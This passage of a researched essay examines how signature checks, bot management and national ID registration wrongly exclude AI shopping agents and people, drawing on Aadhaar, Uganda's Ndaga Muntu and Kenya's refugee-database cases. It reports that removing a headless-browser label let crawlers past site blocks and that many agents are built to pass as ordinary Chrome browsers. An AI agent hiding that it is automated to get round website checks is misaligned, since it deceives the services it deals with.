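A single purchase may have to pass ten checks, on things such as the key, its expiry date, the software and the spending limit. If each check wrongly refuses 0.5% of valid requests, independently of the others, a valid purchase will pass all ten 95.1% of the time (0.995¹⁰) and be refused the other 4.9%. An agent that has to make three such purchases for one trip would fail to finish 14% of the time. To keep wrongful refusals below 1% per purchase, each check could wrongly refuse only about one valid request in a thousand.

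If all ten checks depend on one certificate that is invalid 0.5% of the time, only 0.5% of tasks fail over a year, roughly a tenth as many as when the checks fail independently. But those failures may all fall in one 44-hour stretch, during which none of the agents that rely on the certificate can buy anything.

In May 2019, one of the certificates behind Mozilla's signatures for Firefox add-ons expired. Firefox then disabled almost everybody's add-ons, although the add-ons had not changed, and they stayed off until Mozilla sent out a repair. An AI agent's signature can depend on a chain of certificates in the same way.

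Sometimes an organisation blocks a whole group of agents on purpose. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, an organisation that learns of an attack on a partner can revoke the whole partner. This contained 93% of such attacks, up from 37%, but it would also turn away every partner agent that the attacker had not compromised.

The causes differ in how many agents they stop and in who can put them right.

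| Cause | Agents it stops | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Expired key or certificate | All that depend on it, everywhere | The operator or the certificate's issuer |
| Old copy of a key list | The operator's agents, at one website | The website |
| Wrong clock | Those on one machine | Whoever runs the machine |
| Key list offline | The operator's agents, at websites with no saved copy | The operator |
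| Unrecognised signer | All the signer's agents, at websites that don't know it | The website or its security provider |
| Software that differs from the approved version | Every copy with the change | The operator or whoever approves the software |
| Old revocation list | Agents cleared since the last update, at one website | The website |
| Rule against agents | All agents, at one website | The website |

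Asha can fix none of these unless she runs the agent herself. She may not even learn which one stopped her purchase.

Websites that use the same security company can also make the same mistake. In the merchant census, 119 sites challenged or refused at least one of the two visitors. The researchers identified the bot-management service at 91 of them, and 61 of those used the same one. If that service misjudges an agent, dozens of shops may turn the agent away on the same day, even if they have never dealt with it.

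### Reasons to hide and reasons to refuse

An agent that announces itself is easier to block. The clearest evidence comes from web crawlers. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites with four automated browsers. Three were each blocked on about 7% of sites. The fourth, headless Chromium, which runs without a visible window and sends the word "HeadlessChrome" with its requests, was blocked on 15.2%.

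The researchers then returned to 798 sites that had refused only headless Chromium, after removing the word that identified the browser as headless. Of the 784 that responded, 590 let the browser in. At those sites, the label seems to have mattered more than the browser's behavior. The crawlers weren't acting for customers, so the site owners may have wanted to block them, but the same rule could block an honest shopping agent that labels itself.

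The evidence for shopping agents is weaker. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined four large merchants in detail, and three refused visitors that declared themselves automated. All three admitted an AI assistant working in a person's own browser with that person approving each step. The assistant's browser identified itself as an ordinary one, but the sessions also differed in other ways, so the researchers do not conclude that the declaration caused the refusals.

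Companies that make agents have noticed that identifying an agent makes it easier to block. Perplexity declined to send a label that would have identified its shopping agent to Amazon, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). With that label, Amazon could have blocked the agent without going to court.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven published stable labels and network addresses that a website could check, and six were built to look like the Chrome browser on a home or local connection. If websites turn away agents that identify themselves more often, more operators will probably disguise theirs. Websites would then have to rely more on behaviour to detect agents, which makes mistakes harder to avoid.

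Websites have a financial reason to refuse too many agents. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argued in November 2026 that the website is left paying when a customer disputes an agent's order. Suppose a shop makes 50 rupees on a legitimate order and loses 950 on a fraudulent one. Under the same cost rule as for fingerprint checks, the shop should refuse an order when it thinks the chance of fraud is above 5%. If a wrongful refusal also costs the customer the equivalent of 200 rupees, a shop that counted this loss would refuse only above about 21%. Orders with a fraud risk between 5% and 21% are therefore worth accepting overall, but the shop does better by refusing them. Making the agent's operator pay half the fraud loss would raise the shop's own cut-off to 9.5%.

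In Jharkhand, ration dealers passed between a third and a half of the government's cuts on to cardholders in the areas with the most recorded stock. Websites that must pay for agents' mistakes might likewise shift the burden by turning agents away. This is an inference from the incentives, because the Jharkhand trial was about grain and the merchant census could not establish why any site refused a visitor.

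Shops should be more welcoming to agents than ration dealers were to cardholders, because a shop that refuses an agent loses a sale and perhaps a customer, whereas a cardholder in Jharkhand often had nowhere else to go. Cloudflare expects that blocking intermediaries will stop working once most web traffic comes from agents. Competition is less likely to stop a bank or a benefits office from refusing agents, because their customers cannot easily leave.

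### Who goes without

Blind people have more to lose than most when a website blocks an agent. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that operate a computer for blind users, argues that such agents could be especially valuable to people who face substantial barriers in ordinary software. It also found that the agents regularly misidentified things on the screen, planned badly and lost track of the user's constraints. People who depend on these agents therefore have trouble completing tasks even when websites allow them. If a website blocks the agent, they have to navigate pages they may have needed the agent's help with, and perhaps solve a CAPTCHA.

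The ACLU warns in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* that Amazon's legal argument against Perplexity could also apply to older tools, such as screen readers, which read pages aloud, and software that adjusts text for people with cognitive disabilities. The appeals court's August ruling in Perplexity's favour makes that less likely for now, but Amazon still blocked Muse the following month.

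If websites exempted assistive agents, an agent would need some way to claim the exemption. An "assistive" label would reveal to every website that the user probably has a disability. Flanagan worries about this sort of disclosure when agents carry details of their users' needs. Flanagan also suggests that a service may not need to identify an agent at all. That seems right for a public timetable. A railway that let any well-behaved visitor read its timetable would help blind travellers without asking who they are. Buying a ticket is harder because the railway has a legitimate interest in who is spending the money.

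Small operators may also be turned away because their agents send too little traffic. According to Agent Community's opinion piece *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Cloudflare's programme for recognised agents requires a minimum volume of traffic and drops agents that go quiet. Someone whose home-made agent books two train journeys a month would probably never qualify, even if she signed its requests correctly. Her easiest option may be to run the agent in her own browser, so that the railway mistakes its requests for hers.

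## Who is shut out at registration

Failure rates at the scanner don't count people who never reach a check. These people may have no ID, an ID with a mistake in it, or a correct ID that nobody has linked to the relevant record. The owner of a home-made agent can at least send it to the railway's website and see it refused.

### Jharkhand's cancelled ration cards

On 27 March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary, its top civil servant, said every ration card without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. The state had already declared nearly 300,000 cards invalid. In September its government listed the mass cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its main achievements. Nobody told the cardholders, according to Drèze and colleagues, and three years later the state had still not released the list of cancelled cards.

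The economists who ran the Jharkhand trial sampled 3,901 cards, and the state cancelled 213 of them between 2016 and 2018. The Wire reported that only 26 of the 213 were fake, so about 88% belonged to real households. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 83% to 92%. A real household isn't always eligible, but most households in rural Jharkhand are, and Drèze and colleagues say the cancellations had little to do with eligibility.

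The number of cards the state cancelled is disputed, largely because its own figures for 2017 ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The lower figure fits the survey better. The state cancelled about 6% of cards in the trial's ten districts, which would come to roughly 280,000 statewide if Jharkhand's other districts were similar and lost cards at the same rate. A total of 1.16 million would be about a quarter of all the cards in the state, though it may include cards cancelled earlier. Even on the lower figure, nearly 250,000 real households, with more than a million people in them, lost their cards.

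One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl from Simdega district who died on 28 September 2017. Neighbours and activists said that her family had been without rations and that she had asked for rice before she died. The government blamed malaria. Both hunger and malaria may have contributed, since a badly fed child is less likely to survive an infection. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. The Wire describes her death as the first in a series of alleged starvation deaths in Jharkhand. Any count of these deaths would depend on whether one believed the family or the government in each case.

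Officially, 99.7% of India's ration cards are now linked to Aadhaar, but this history matters when interpreting that figure. If 90 of 100 cards are linked, officials can reach 100% by linking the other ten or by cancelling them.

### Uganda's missing cards and wrong birthdays

Uganda launched its national ID, known as Ndaga Muntu, in 2014, mainly as a security project. It later became a condition for health care and for a cash grant to people over 80. For *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues interviewed 459 people about the effects, including 263 women and older people and 162 health workers and administrators.

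Public health centres have required the card since 2019. Before that, Uganda had no single, rigid ID rule for health care, according to CHRGJ (2021). In February 2021 the researchers were at a health centre in Kayunga when a pregnant woman arrived bleeding. Health workers told her they would not treat her without her card.

Cioffi and colleagues estimated that between 23% and 33% of Ugandan adults had no card. The range comes from two official counts. A 2019 audit found 12.7 million issued cards for about 18.9 million adults, which leaves 33% without one. The interior minister's figure for March 2020 was 15.23 million cards for 19.7 million adults, which leaves 23%. The authority had printed about 3 million more cards but had not handed them out. Both estimates are rough, and probably a little low, because some cardholders had since died.

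People who have a card can still be shut out if its details are wrong. Okye, a blind man of 88, could not prove his date of birth when he registered, and his card gives his age as 79, which is too young for the grant. He would be refused even if a scanner recognised his fingerprint.

ID problems still keep older Ugandans from the SAGE grant. In 2022 the government said that 54,559 older people would miss it because they had no ID, according to Nile Post's *Gov't dragged to court over mandatory use of national IDs by elderly* (2022). allAfrica's *43,000 Elderly Ugandans Locked Out of Sage Benefits Over National ID Errors* (2026) reports that at least 43,000 have complained that wrong birth dates keep them from the grant. Some of them may be too young to qualify. The lower 2026 figure isn't evidence of progress, because it counts complaints about wrong birth dates, while the 2022 figure counts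 people without IDs.

Correcting an error can cost up to 200,000 shillings (US$57), according to ISER's *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System* (2026). That is about eight weeks' income for someone at the national poverty line. A law student wrote in The Observer (Uganda) that a High Court judge accepted in 2025 that the agencies' failings had excluded eligible people from the grant, but ordered no reforms.

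Uganda's campaign to register everyone, which began in May 2025, worked much better for people who were already in the system. It renewed 14.3 million IDs, about 90% of its target, but made only 6.4 million first-time enrolments, or 37% of its target, according to Biometric Update's *Uganda migrates more than 28M records to new national ID system*. Parliament of Uganda's *NIRA seeks thousands of workers to clear ID backlog* (2026) reports that about 10.9 million people were still not on the register by September 2026. That number seems to include children, so it can't be compared with the 2021 share of adults.

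Another 5.4 million cards had been printed but not handed out. The registration authority has 201 staff who deal with the public, and it estimated that distributing the cards would take nine months even with temporary workers. MPs had also heard of people with new cards whose details were not yet active in other offices' systems. Like an unseeded Aadhaar number, such a card is valid but can't be used for the service its owner needs.

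### A correct match in Kenya

Kenyan officials denied national ID cards to thousands of citizens whose fingerprints correctly matched records in a refugee database. During droughts, some Kenyan Somali families had registered their children at refugee camps to get food and medical care. The UN refugee agency began taking refugees' fingerprints in 2007, so the children's prints were on file when they grew up and applied for ID cards.

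The software correctly identified the applicant and the registered refugee as the same person, but officials then assumed that a registered refugee could not be a Kenyan citizen. More accurate matching would only have flagged more people in the same position.

The High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) describes Sahal Abdi Amin, whose uncle registered him at a camp in 2003, when he was eight. He left after four years and finished school in Kenya. Both his parents had Kenyan IDs, and a vetting committee eventually cleared him, but the government still would not give him an ID. People who already had an ID could also lose it. The Elephant reports that a man named Uleh applied to replace a lost card and learned that officials had revoked his ID after finding his fingerprints in the refugee database.

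The court ruled in January 2025 that Kenyans do not lose their citizenship by registering as refugees. It gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone it had already cleared. But the court would not declare people citizens before they were vetted, and it told the government to start vetting them within six months.

Progress since then has been slow. In *Stateless at Home*, Okata (2026) reports the refugee commissioner's figures of at least 14,000 people cleared since 2019 and 26,000 still waiting. At that rate, clearing the rest would take about another 13 years. The petitioners had put the number cleared in two counties at 19,714, perhaps because they counted people whom committees had approved but whose names were still in the database. Adan Gure, who says a committee vetted him in 2020 and promised him an ID within three months, was still waiting in April 2026.

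Kenyans without an ID cannot register a SIM card or open a bank account. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes tens of thousands of them as de facto stateless, because no government treats them as citizens in practice.

### Tying an agent to a verified person

An operator can give an AI agent a new key in milliseconds, but the people behind the agent might have to wait years for registration, because several proposed designs link each agent to a verified person or company.

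*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. Binding can make fraud harder. The paper mentions a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts, which would have been much harder if every account had needed a different verified person. Binding also gives anyone harmed by an agent somebody to hold responsible. Websites don't need to see a name, because a trusted intermediary could keep it and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a legal dispute.

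A personhood credential, proposed in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), reveals even less. It proves that its holder is a real person without showing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms. The credential relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. If Asha's agent carried such a proof, the railway could limit each customer to four tickets without learning her name. Srikanth Nadhamuni, UIDAI's former head of technology, co-wrote the paper.

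Governments don't have to issue these credentials, but national ID is an obvious place to start. A digital wallet, an app that stores credentials on a phone, could hold one based on the national register. Adler and colleagues suggest building on existing credentials such as digital driving licences, and Chan and colleagues leave open how binding might use national wallets. A wallet that takes its data from the register would copy the register's mistakes, including Okye's date of birth.

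Suppose Hodan, a Kenyan whose parents once registered her at a refugee camp, wants an AI agent to buy her a bus ticket. The bus company accepts only agents linked to a verified person, and the wallet that provides the proof depends on the national register.

1. The registrar finds Hodan's fingerprints in the refugee database and refuses her an ID.
2. Without an ID, she cannot register a SIM card or open a bank account, so she has no phone number or bank card in her own name.
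3. The wallet's issuer cannot find her in the national register and gives her no credential.
4. The agent's operator therefore has nothing to bind the agent to. It can turn Hodan away as a customer or let her use an unbound agent.
5. The bus company checks the agent's signature, software and spending limit, finds nothing wrong, and refuses it because it has no verified person behind it.

The first two steps already happen in Kenya. The others are an inference from how binding would work. Hodan could ask a cousin to buy the ticket with his agent, though some people have no one to ask. The cousin's name would then be in the records, and he would have to answer for anything that went wrong.

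### What a perfect check would miss

Let e be the share of adults who lack the required ID, and r the share of valid requests from everyone else that the agent check wrongly refuses. If each adult makes one request, the share who can use the service through an agent is

(1 − e) × (1 − r).

In a country of 100 million adults where 5% lack the ID, a check that wrongly refuses 1% of valid requests would let 94.05 million people through. A perfect check would raise this to 95 million, helping 950,000 people but none of the 5 million without the ID. Its operator could still truthfully report a false rejection rate of zero, because people without the ID have no agent bound to it and so never make a request that counts toward the rate.

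An enrolment gap of 5% is realistic. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) puts Aadhaar enrolment at 94% of India's population, although other figures are higher, and Uganda's gap was several times as large in 2021. The average also doesn't show who is missing. Senior officials told Cioffi and colleagues that at least 50,000 older Ugandans had no ID or had one with errors. If all of them were over 80, they would make up about a quarter of that age group.

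How much Hodan loses depends on what she could do before. If the bus company already demands an ID from every passenger, she loses nothing more from its rule for agents. She does lose something when a service that used to deal with anyone, such as a shoe shop, starts requiring a verified person behind every agent. She could still buy the shoes herself on the shop's website, unless she depended on an agent to use it.

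### Would several issuers or anonymous proofs help?

Supporters of these designs know about the problem. Adler and colleagues put equitable access first among the four areas that need careful management, and Chan and colleagues want agents to be capable of binding but not necessarily required to use it.

Adler and colleagues also favour having several issuers, so that someone refused by one can try another. This could help a great deal if the issuers make unrelated mistakes. If three issuers each miss a random 5% of adults, only 0.0125% would have no credential, or 12,500 people out of 100 million. But if 4% of adults lack a document that every issuer demands, adding issuers will not help them. Kenya looks more like the second case, because banks and phone companies all ask for the same national ID. More issuers also weaken the limit of one credential per person. If a website trusts five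 issuers, a well-documented person could open five accounts while Hodan still cannot open one.

Issuers have no technical reason to insist on a single document, and could accept other evidence from people who lack it. Ugandans once used voter IDs, driving permits and baptismal cards to get government services, according to Global Press Journal. Unwanted Witness reports that Uganda's health ministry said in March 2021 that only people with a national ID could have COVID-19 vaccines, but dropped the rule after Unwanted Witness and another organisation sued.

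It may be harder to persuade websites to accept the alternatives. A website that loses money to fraud has a reason to trust only the strictest issuers. Governments can also stop accepting a document people have relied on for years. In 2025 India's election commission decided Aadhaar was no longer enough to prove citizenship for voter registration in Bihar. Extra evidence did not help Sahal Abdi Amin, because a fingerprint in the wrong database outweighed a birth certificate and parents' IDs.

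Anonymous proofs might encourage someone to register who had stayed away for fear of being tracked, but they do little for Hodan and Okye, who both want to be registered. If Okye tried to use his wallet to prove anonymously that he was over 80, the proof would fail even if the cryptography worked flawlessly, because his record lists his age as 79.

Requiring binding only for high-risk acts would probably help more people. Chan and colleagues accept that binding will not suit every use, partly because losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowing. Hodan's agent could then look up buses and compare fares without a verified person behind it. But most errands end in a payment. If planning a journey takes ten steps and only the payment requires binding, her agent can do the other nine but cannot buy the ticket.

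It also matters what counts as "high-risk." Pensions and medical care probably would, and Ugandans who lack a correct card have gone without both. For purchases, a limit on the amount might be fairer. A bus company paid in advance loses little by not knowing who sent the agent, unless it worries that someone will buy up all the seats to resell them.

Chan and colleagues' definition includes companies, so an operator or a charity could also bind Hodan's agent to its own name and answer for what the agent does. This seems the most promising option for someone with no documents, because it doesn't require any. However, the organisation would be responsible for customers it might not be able to trace, so it would probably limit their spending, charge them more or start asking for ID itself.

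### What registration would cost small operators

Operators may also have to register, and a fixed cost is highest per user for the smallest operators. If verifying an operator and checking its agent cost $2,000 a year (an invented figure), an operator with a million users would pay a fifth of a cent per user, while one with ten users would pay $200 per user. If every software change needed a new check, a small project that released weekly updates would need 52 checks a year.

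Open-source agents pose another problem because the developer who publishes the code usually does not run it. Other people download it, change it and run their own copies. Binding every copy to the developer would make her responsible for agents she cannot see or stop. Binding each copy to the person running it is fairer, but then everyone who wants to try the software must be verified. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that certifying AI companies could achieve little if many people modify and run their own agents.

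Some open-source developers also work under pseudonyms. A register that required legal names would shut them out, but a personhood credential could let them show that a real person was responsible without revealing who.

A registration fee also doesn't guarantee that only honest operators will pay it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The study found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

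Registering agents could be cheaper if it worked like issuing the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has issued these certificates free since 2015. It can afford to because its software checks only that the applicant controls the web address, not who the applicant is. A register of agents could give any operator a key on the same terms and reserve the expensive identity check for operators whose agents handle other people's money.

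## Fallbacks, appeals and correction

Devaki Bai, an 80-year-old single woman in a Delhi slum, went without rations for most of 2023 because scanners no longer matched her fingerprints. Iris scans also failed after her cataract surgery. The Wire reports that she wrote to the local magistrate to say she could not afford the 100-rupee update fee or repeated trips to government offices, but got no reply. She got her grain only after an activist filed a freedom-of-information request to have someone added to collect it for her.

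Putting a wrongful refusal right takes five steps.

1. The person learns that the check has refused her, and why.
2. She gets the service another way in the meantime.
3. She reaches someone with the power to decide her case.
4. Somebody corrects the record, so that the next check succeeds.
5. She receives compensation for what she lost.

Bai eventually got her grain another way. Nobody seems to have fixed the match or made up for the missing months.

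### Where redress fails in India

UIDAI does not explain why a check fails. Nikhil Dey, an activist in Rajasthan, told The Wire that officials simply tell people to keep updating their data. Without a reason, a customer cannot know whether to wash her hands, pay for a new scan or complain about a broken device.

The usual fallback is a one-time code sent to a mobile phone. Bonjh Hembrom, an 88-year-old farmer in Jharkhand, has no phone, so he went home without grain when his fingerprints failed. Sukra Oram, a woman in her eighties in Odisha, could not straighten her fingers enough to use the scanner. She went without rations and her pension for the last 16 months of her life.

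A fallback's usefulness depends on how many of the people who fail the normal check can use it. Suppose 80% of cardholders in a village have a phone number linked to Aadhaar, but only 30% of those with unreadable fingerprints do. A code sent to the phone would then help only 30% of the people who need it, so the village average would overstate its usefulness.

The person who sees an authentication failure usually has no authority to decide what happens next. Manoj Bopai, who ran the ration shop in Hembrom's village, cleaned customers' hands with sanitiser and tried every finger, but the device still failed to authenticate some customers.

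Correcting a record takes time and money, and a new scan does little for a finger with no ridges left. UIDAI charges 700 rupees to update someone's biometrics at home, more than half of Oram's 1,200-rupee pension payment. The economists Reetika Khera and Amod Moharil surveyed 288 people at Aadhaar centres in Delhi, and 40% of those excluded by authentication errors had needed more than one visit. The survey would have missed anyone too frail to reach a centre.

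The Wire found no way for people to seek compensation for a false rejection. India's National Food Security Act does promise a cash allowance to entitled people who do not receive their grain, but that allowance does not cover a missed pension, lost wages or update fees.

### Exemptions on paper

UIDAI issued a circular on exemptions on 24 October 2017, less than a month after Santoshi Kumari's death. According to Factly's *While UIDAI requests States not to deny benefits to those without Aadhaar*, the circular asked states not to deny benefits to people without Aadhaar and set out how to handle exceptions.

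The evidence on its use is discouraging. Rediff's *No essential service can be denied for want of Aadhaar* describes how UIDAI had to repeat the instruction in February 2018, after reports that people without Aadhaar had failed to get hospital treatment. Critics in The Quint's *UIDAI’s ‘Don’t Deny Services Over Aadhaar’ Order Dubbed Eyewash* said the order needed to come from the government. They had a point, because UIDAI doesn't run the hospitals or ration shops. Years after the circular, the family in Domkal lost its rations for lack of an Aadhaar card.

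A government memo of December 2017, reproduced in UIDAI's *Guidelines on use of Aadhaar under section 7 of the Aadhaar Act* (2019), required departments to record every benefit they gave based on another document, preferably in an electronic register, and to audit the entries periodically. These registers could show how often officials use the exemption, but no national total seems to be public.

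The rules also treat people who have no Aadhaar number differently from people whose biometrics fail to match. UIDAI's *Guidelines on publishing Gazette notification, under provision of section 7* (2025) contain a template that departments must follow unless they consult UIDAI. An adult who has no Aadhaar number can show an enrolment slip and another document, such as a voter card. An adult whose biometrics fail must try another biometric or a one-time code, "wherever feasible and admissible". If neither is possible, the department may accept an Aadhaar document after checking its digital signature, usually by scanning a QR code.

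The template therefore gives Hembrom no right to use his voter card, and the QR code helps only people who still have their Aadhaar document. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) mentions a poor widow in Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card and could not easily recover her number, because most of the procedures required a registered phone number or email address.

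The social justice ministry issued new rules on 14 October 2026. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), they allow alternative documents when someone has no Aadhaar and set out a procedure for when biometrics fail. If the ministry followed UIDAI's template, the alternative documents will not help people with worn fingerprints. Because the rules come from one ministry, they probably don't affect ration shops.

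Face authentication could help people whose fingerprints fail, but many blind and low-vision people cannot complete it alone. Amar Jain, a lawyer, took the problem back to the Supreme Court because earlier directions had produced no workable solution. *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the court warned the government and UIDAI that it would hold them in contempt if they did not provide a detailed response and a fixed timeline. The Supreme Court can compel an answer, which Bai's magistrate apparently did not do, but few people who are refused grain can take their case that far.

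### Complaints without an owner

UIDAI's contact centre received 48,041 complaints about authentication in 2017–18 and 446,269 in 2018–19. UIDAI reported to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that it resolved exactly as many complaints as it received in 2018–19 in each category, including authentication, enrolment and updates. Such exact matches would be very unlikely with 7.1 million complaints, especially as another 14,555 were left over from the year before. Staff may have marked complaints as resolved once they had replied or passed them on.

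The figures for unresolved complaints are also confusing. At the end of 2019, UIDAI's daily report listed 58,697 complaints as pending, 6,326 of them for more than 30 days. But the auditors found 26,247 technical support complaints more than a month old, over four times as many, and did not explain the difference. By March 2021, 48,000 complaints were pending, 7,020 of them for more than 30 days.

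UIDAI's central system did not record complaints made directly to its regional offices. If a regional office failed to resolve a complaint, nobody passed it to a higher level, so the person had to file a new one. A three-month wait could appear in the records as three shorter waits. UIDAI told the auditors in October 2020 that it was building a single system, but in their final report they still called its handling of grievances "ineffective".

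Going to court instead is difficult. Under section 47 of the Aadhaar Act, courts could originally hear a criminal complaint only if UIDAI or someone it had authorised brought it. A 2019 amendment let individuals complain about certain offences, including impersonation and unauthorised disclosure of their data, but wrongly rejecting a fingerprint is not one of them. People can still challenge a denial of benefits in the higher courts, as Jain did over face authentication, but that takes a lawyer and time.

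Responsibility is also split. UIDAI keeps the record and runs the match, while the department decides whether a failed match means no grain and has to provide the fallback. The cardholder has to update her biometrics and usually pay for it. She can be left without rations while UIDAI correctly refers her to the department about benefits and the department correctly refers her back to UIDAI about the match.

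### Five suggestions, and the case against overrides

Muralidharan and colleagues draw five suggestions from a decade of studying these programmes. The most concrete is to add offline fallbacks. Someone who always uses the same ration shop might need only one online check a year, to confirm that she is still alive. For the rest of the year, the shop's device would check her offline, and the dealer would upload the records monthly. Before cancelling a card, the government would ideally both visit the household and confirm that nobody had used the card for at least 12 months.

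They also want governments to put better service ahead of savings, for instance by letting people collect rations anywhere in India. Call centres would ring thousands of beneficiaries a day to find out who was not receiving their benefits, an approach that improved services in a trial in Telangana. National household surveys would include questions about Aadhaar. They ask officials to admit that lower spending can mean that people are being excluded, and critics to accept that stopping theft matters too.

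The evidence for offline checks is weaker than the evidence for fallbacks in general. In Jharkhand, exclusion was no worse in online shops than in offline ones. Andhra Pradesh did better, but it also gave officials generous overrides and introduced its cards slowly. In its Krishna district, a village official could vouch for someone when the technology failed. About 2% of beneficiaries there reported being denied rations because of such failures, though officials apparently resolved these cases quickly. Krishna is the state's richest district, so other places may find its system harder to copy.

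The main objection to overrides is that they let fraud back in. A dealer who can serve people without a match can also record sales to people who never came. In Andhra Pradesh, leakage fell only among people who had enrolled for a smartcard, which suggests that manual payments remained easier to steal. Similarly, when the government paid cooking gas subsidies through Aadhaar-linked accounts, purchases by eligible households fell by 11% to 14%, then recovered after the policy ended. Muralidharan and colleagues think the fall mostly reflected less fraud, although some genuine households may have lost out.

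Officials who profit from fraud may also exaggerate the technology's failures. Andhra Pradesh's leaders nearly scrapped the smartcards because of negative reports from lower-level officials, some of whom could no longer steal as easily. Random calls to beneficiaries are harder to manipulate than complaints passed up through those officials.

Auditing can make false overrides much less attractive to dishonest dealers. Suppose a dealer gains 500 rupees from each false override, and a call centre checks a random 5% of all overrides. Cheating then loses money on average if the penalty for getting caught exceeds 10,000 rupees. Losing the shop's licence would probably cost more than that, judging by the bribes Jharkhand dealers expected to pay for one. This works only if the call centre reaches the right people and the government acts on what they say, but both seem easier than making worn fingerprints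 readable again.

### What a rejected or delisted operator learns

Cloudflare gives some bot operators a better explanation of a rejection than UIDAI gives cardholders. According to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, applying to Cloudflare's directory used to feel like a black box to operators. Since August 2026, they have been able to see whether a submission is waiting, accepted or rejected. A rejection comes with a reason and steps for fixing the problem, and the operator can then resubmit.

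Software now does the initial review of bots submitted to Cloudflare, because yearly submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023. It looks for duplicates, checks that the bot's name is specific enough, and tests whether its signature or network address works as claimed. It marks the concern in any doubtful submission and passes it to Cloudflare's staff. A rejected applicant therefore gets a reason and a chance to correct the record, though Cloudflare, which rejected the application, still makes the final decision.

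Cloudflare removes verified bots from its allowlist for breaches that include misdescribing a bot's purpose, leaving software unpatched and having an attacker take over the service's network addresses. An honest operator could therefore be removed because someone else attacked it, and would need a way to be reinstated quickly.

In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuing checks on whether approved bots follow robots.txt and slow down when a website tells them they are sending too many requests. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare will use the results to give each bot a "trust band" and publish it with the behaviour behind it. Websites will later be able to set the lowest band they accept, but Cloudflare has not set a date.

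Publishing the behaviour behind a band should tell operators roughly why their bot's standing has fallen. Cloudflare also gave a public explanation when it delisted Perplexity's crawler in 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Delists And Blocks Perplexity From Crawling Websites* reports that Cloudflare investigated after its customers complained, and concluded that Perplexity was evading website rules. Cloudflare might not publish a blog post about a less famous operator.

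Laxman describes resubmission for rejected applicants but no appeal for operators whose bots are delisted. Those operators may be able to contact customer support or apply again, but neither option would give them an independent decision or a deadline for one.

Even a successful appeal to Cloudflare might not restore access. Cloudflare stopped letting verified bots through automatically in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. Access now also depends on the bot's category, and each website can set its own rules. Laxman says Cloudflare plans to show operators how websites treat their bots and, in the longer term, to let them ask websites for access. Until then, responsibility is divided much as it is between UIDAI and the departments. Cloudflare and the railway can each blame the other for blocking Asha's agent, because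 Cloudflare assigned the label and the railway chose to act on it.

Asha has even less information than the operator. The submission page belongs to the operator's account, and she has no standing in Cloudflare's review. If thousands of people use the same agent service and a few of them use it to scrape websites, the service's trust band could fall for everyone. Asha might then lose access because of what strangers did, and see only a message that her agent could not finish the booking.

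Even if she can buy the ticket herself, she doesn't know whether to complain to the railway, the operator or Cloudflare, and she can't correct a record that belongs to someone else. If the fare rises from 900 to 1,300 rupees while she tries to find out, nobody clearly owes her the 400-rupee difference. These are inferences from how the system works, because nobody seems to have measured what happens to users of blocked agents.

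### Reasons, limits, receipts and reversal

Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, proposes that services plan for mistakes as well as check credentials. Under the scheme in *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a railway would check who sent an agent, what that person had allowed it to do, and whether the order was within the railway's own limits. If any check failed, the railway would refuse politely and give a reason.

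A useful reason would show her who was responsible for the problem. If the message is "Your agent's key has expired", she can contact the operator. If it is "we do not accept agents", she can use the railway's own booking page. Railways will not want to disclose everything, because a fraudster who learns that his mouse moved too straight can adjust it. A general reason and a reference number might be enough, as long as someone at the railway can look up the details.

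Loosemore's other measures limit the harm when the railway wrongly accepts an order. A spending cap sets a maximum loss. The railway asks Asha for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, and then sends her a receipt so she can see what the agent did. She can also challenge or undo it.

Being able to undo a sale can also reduce wrongful refusals. The shop that makes 50 rupees on a good order and loses 950 on a fraudulent one breaks even at a 5% chance of fraud, so it refuses orders above that. If it could reverse enough bad orders to cut its average loss on a fraudulent order to 450 rupees, it could raise that limit to 10%. A short cancellation period need not be expensive either. If 5% of customers cancel and each cancellation costs the railway 20 rupees, the average cost is one rupee per ticket.

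Some actions are difficult to undo, such as taking a train journey or disclosing private information. Loosemore says early payment schemes show that this approach can work, but he does not know whether it will carry over to benefits, health or housing. His diagram also contains the rule "No signature, no entry", which would turn away honest agents that cannot sign. The rule does not stop agents that use the customer's own browser, and Loosemore warns that a service may be unable to tell these apart from the customer. Fresh confirmation, caps and reversal are more useful against such agents because they apply whether the customer or an agent is clicking.

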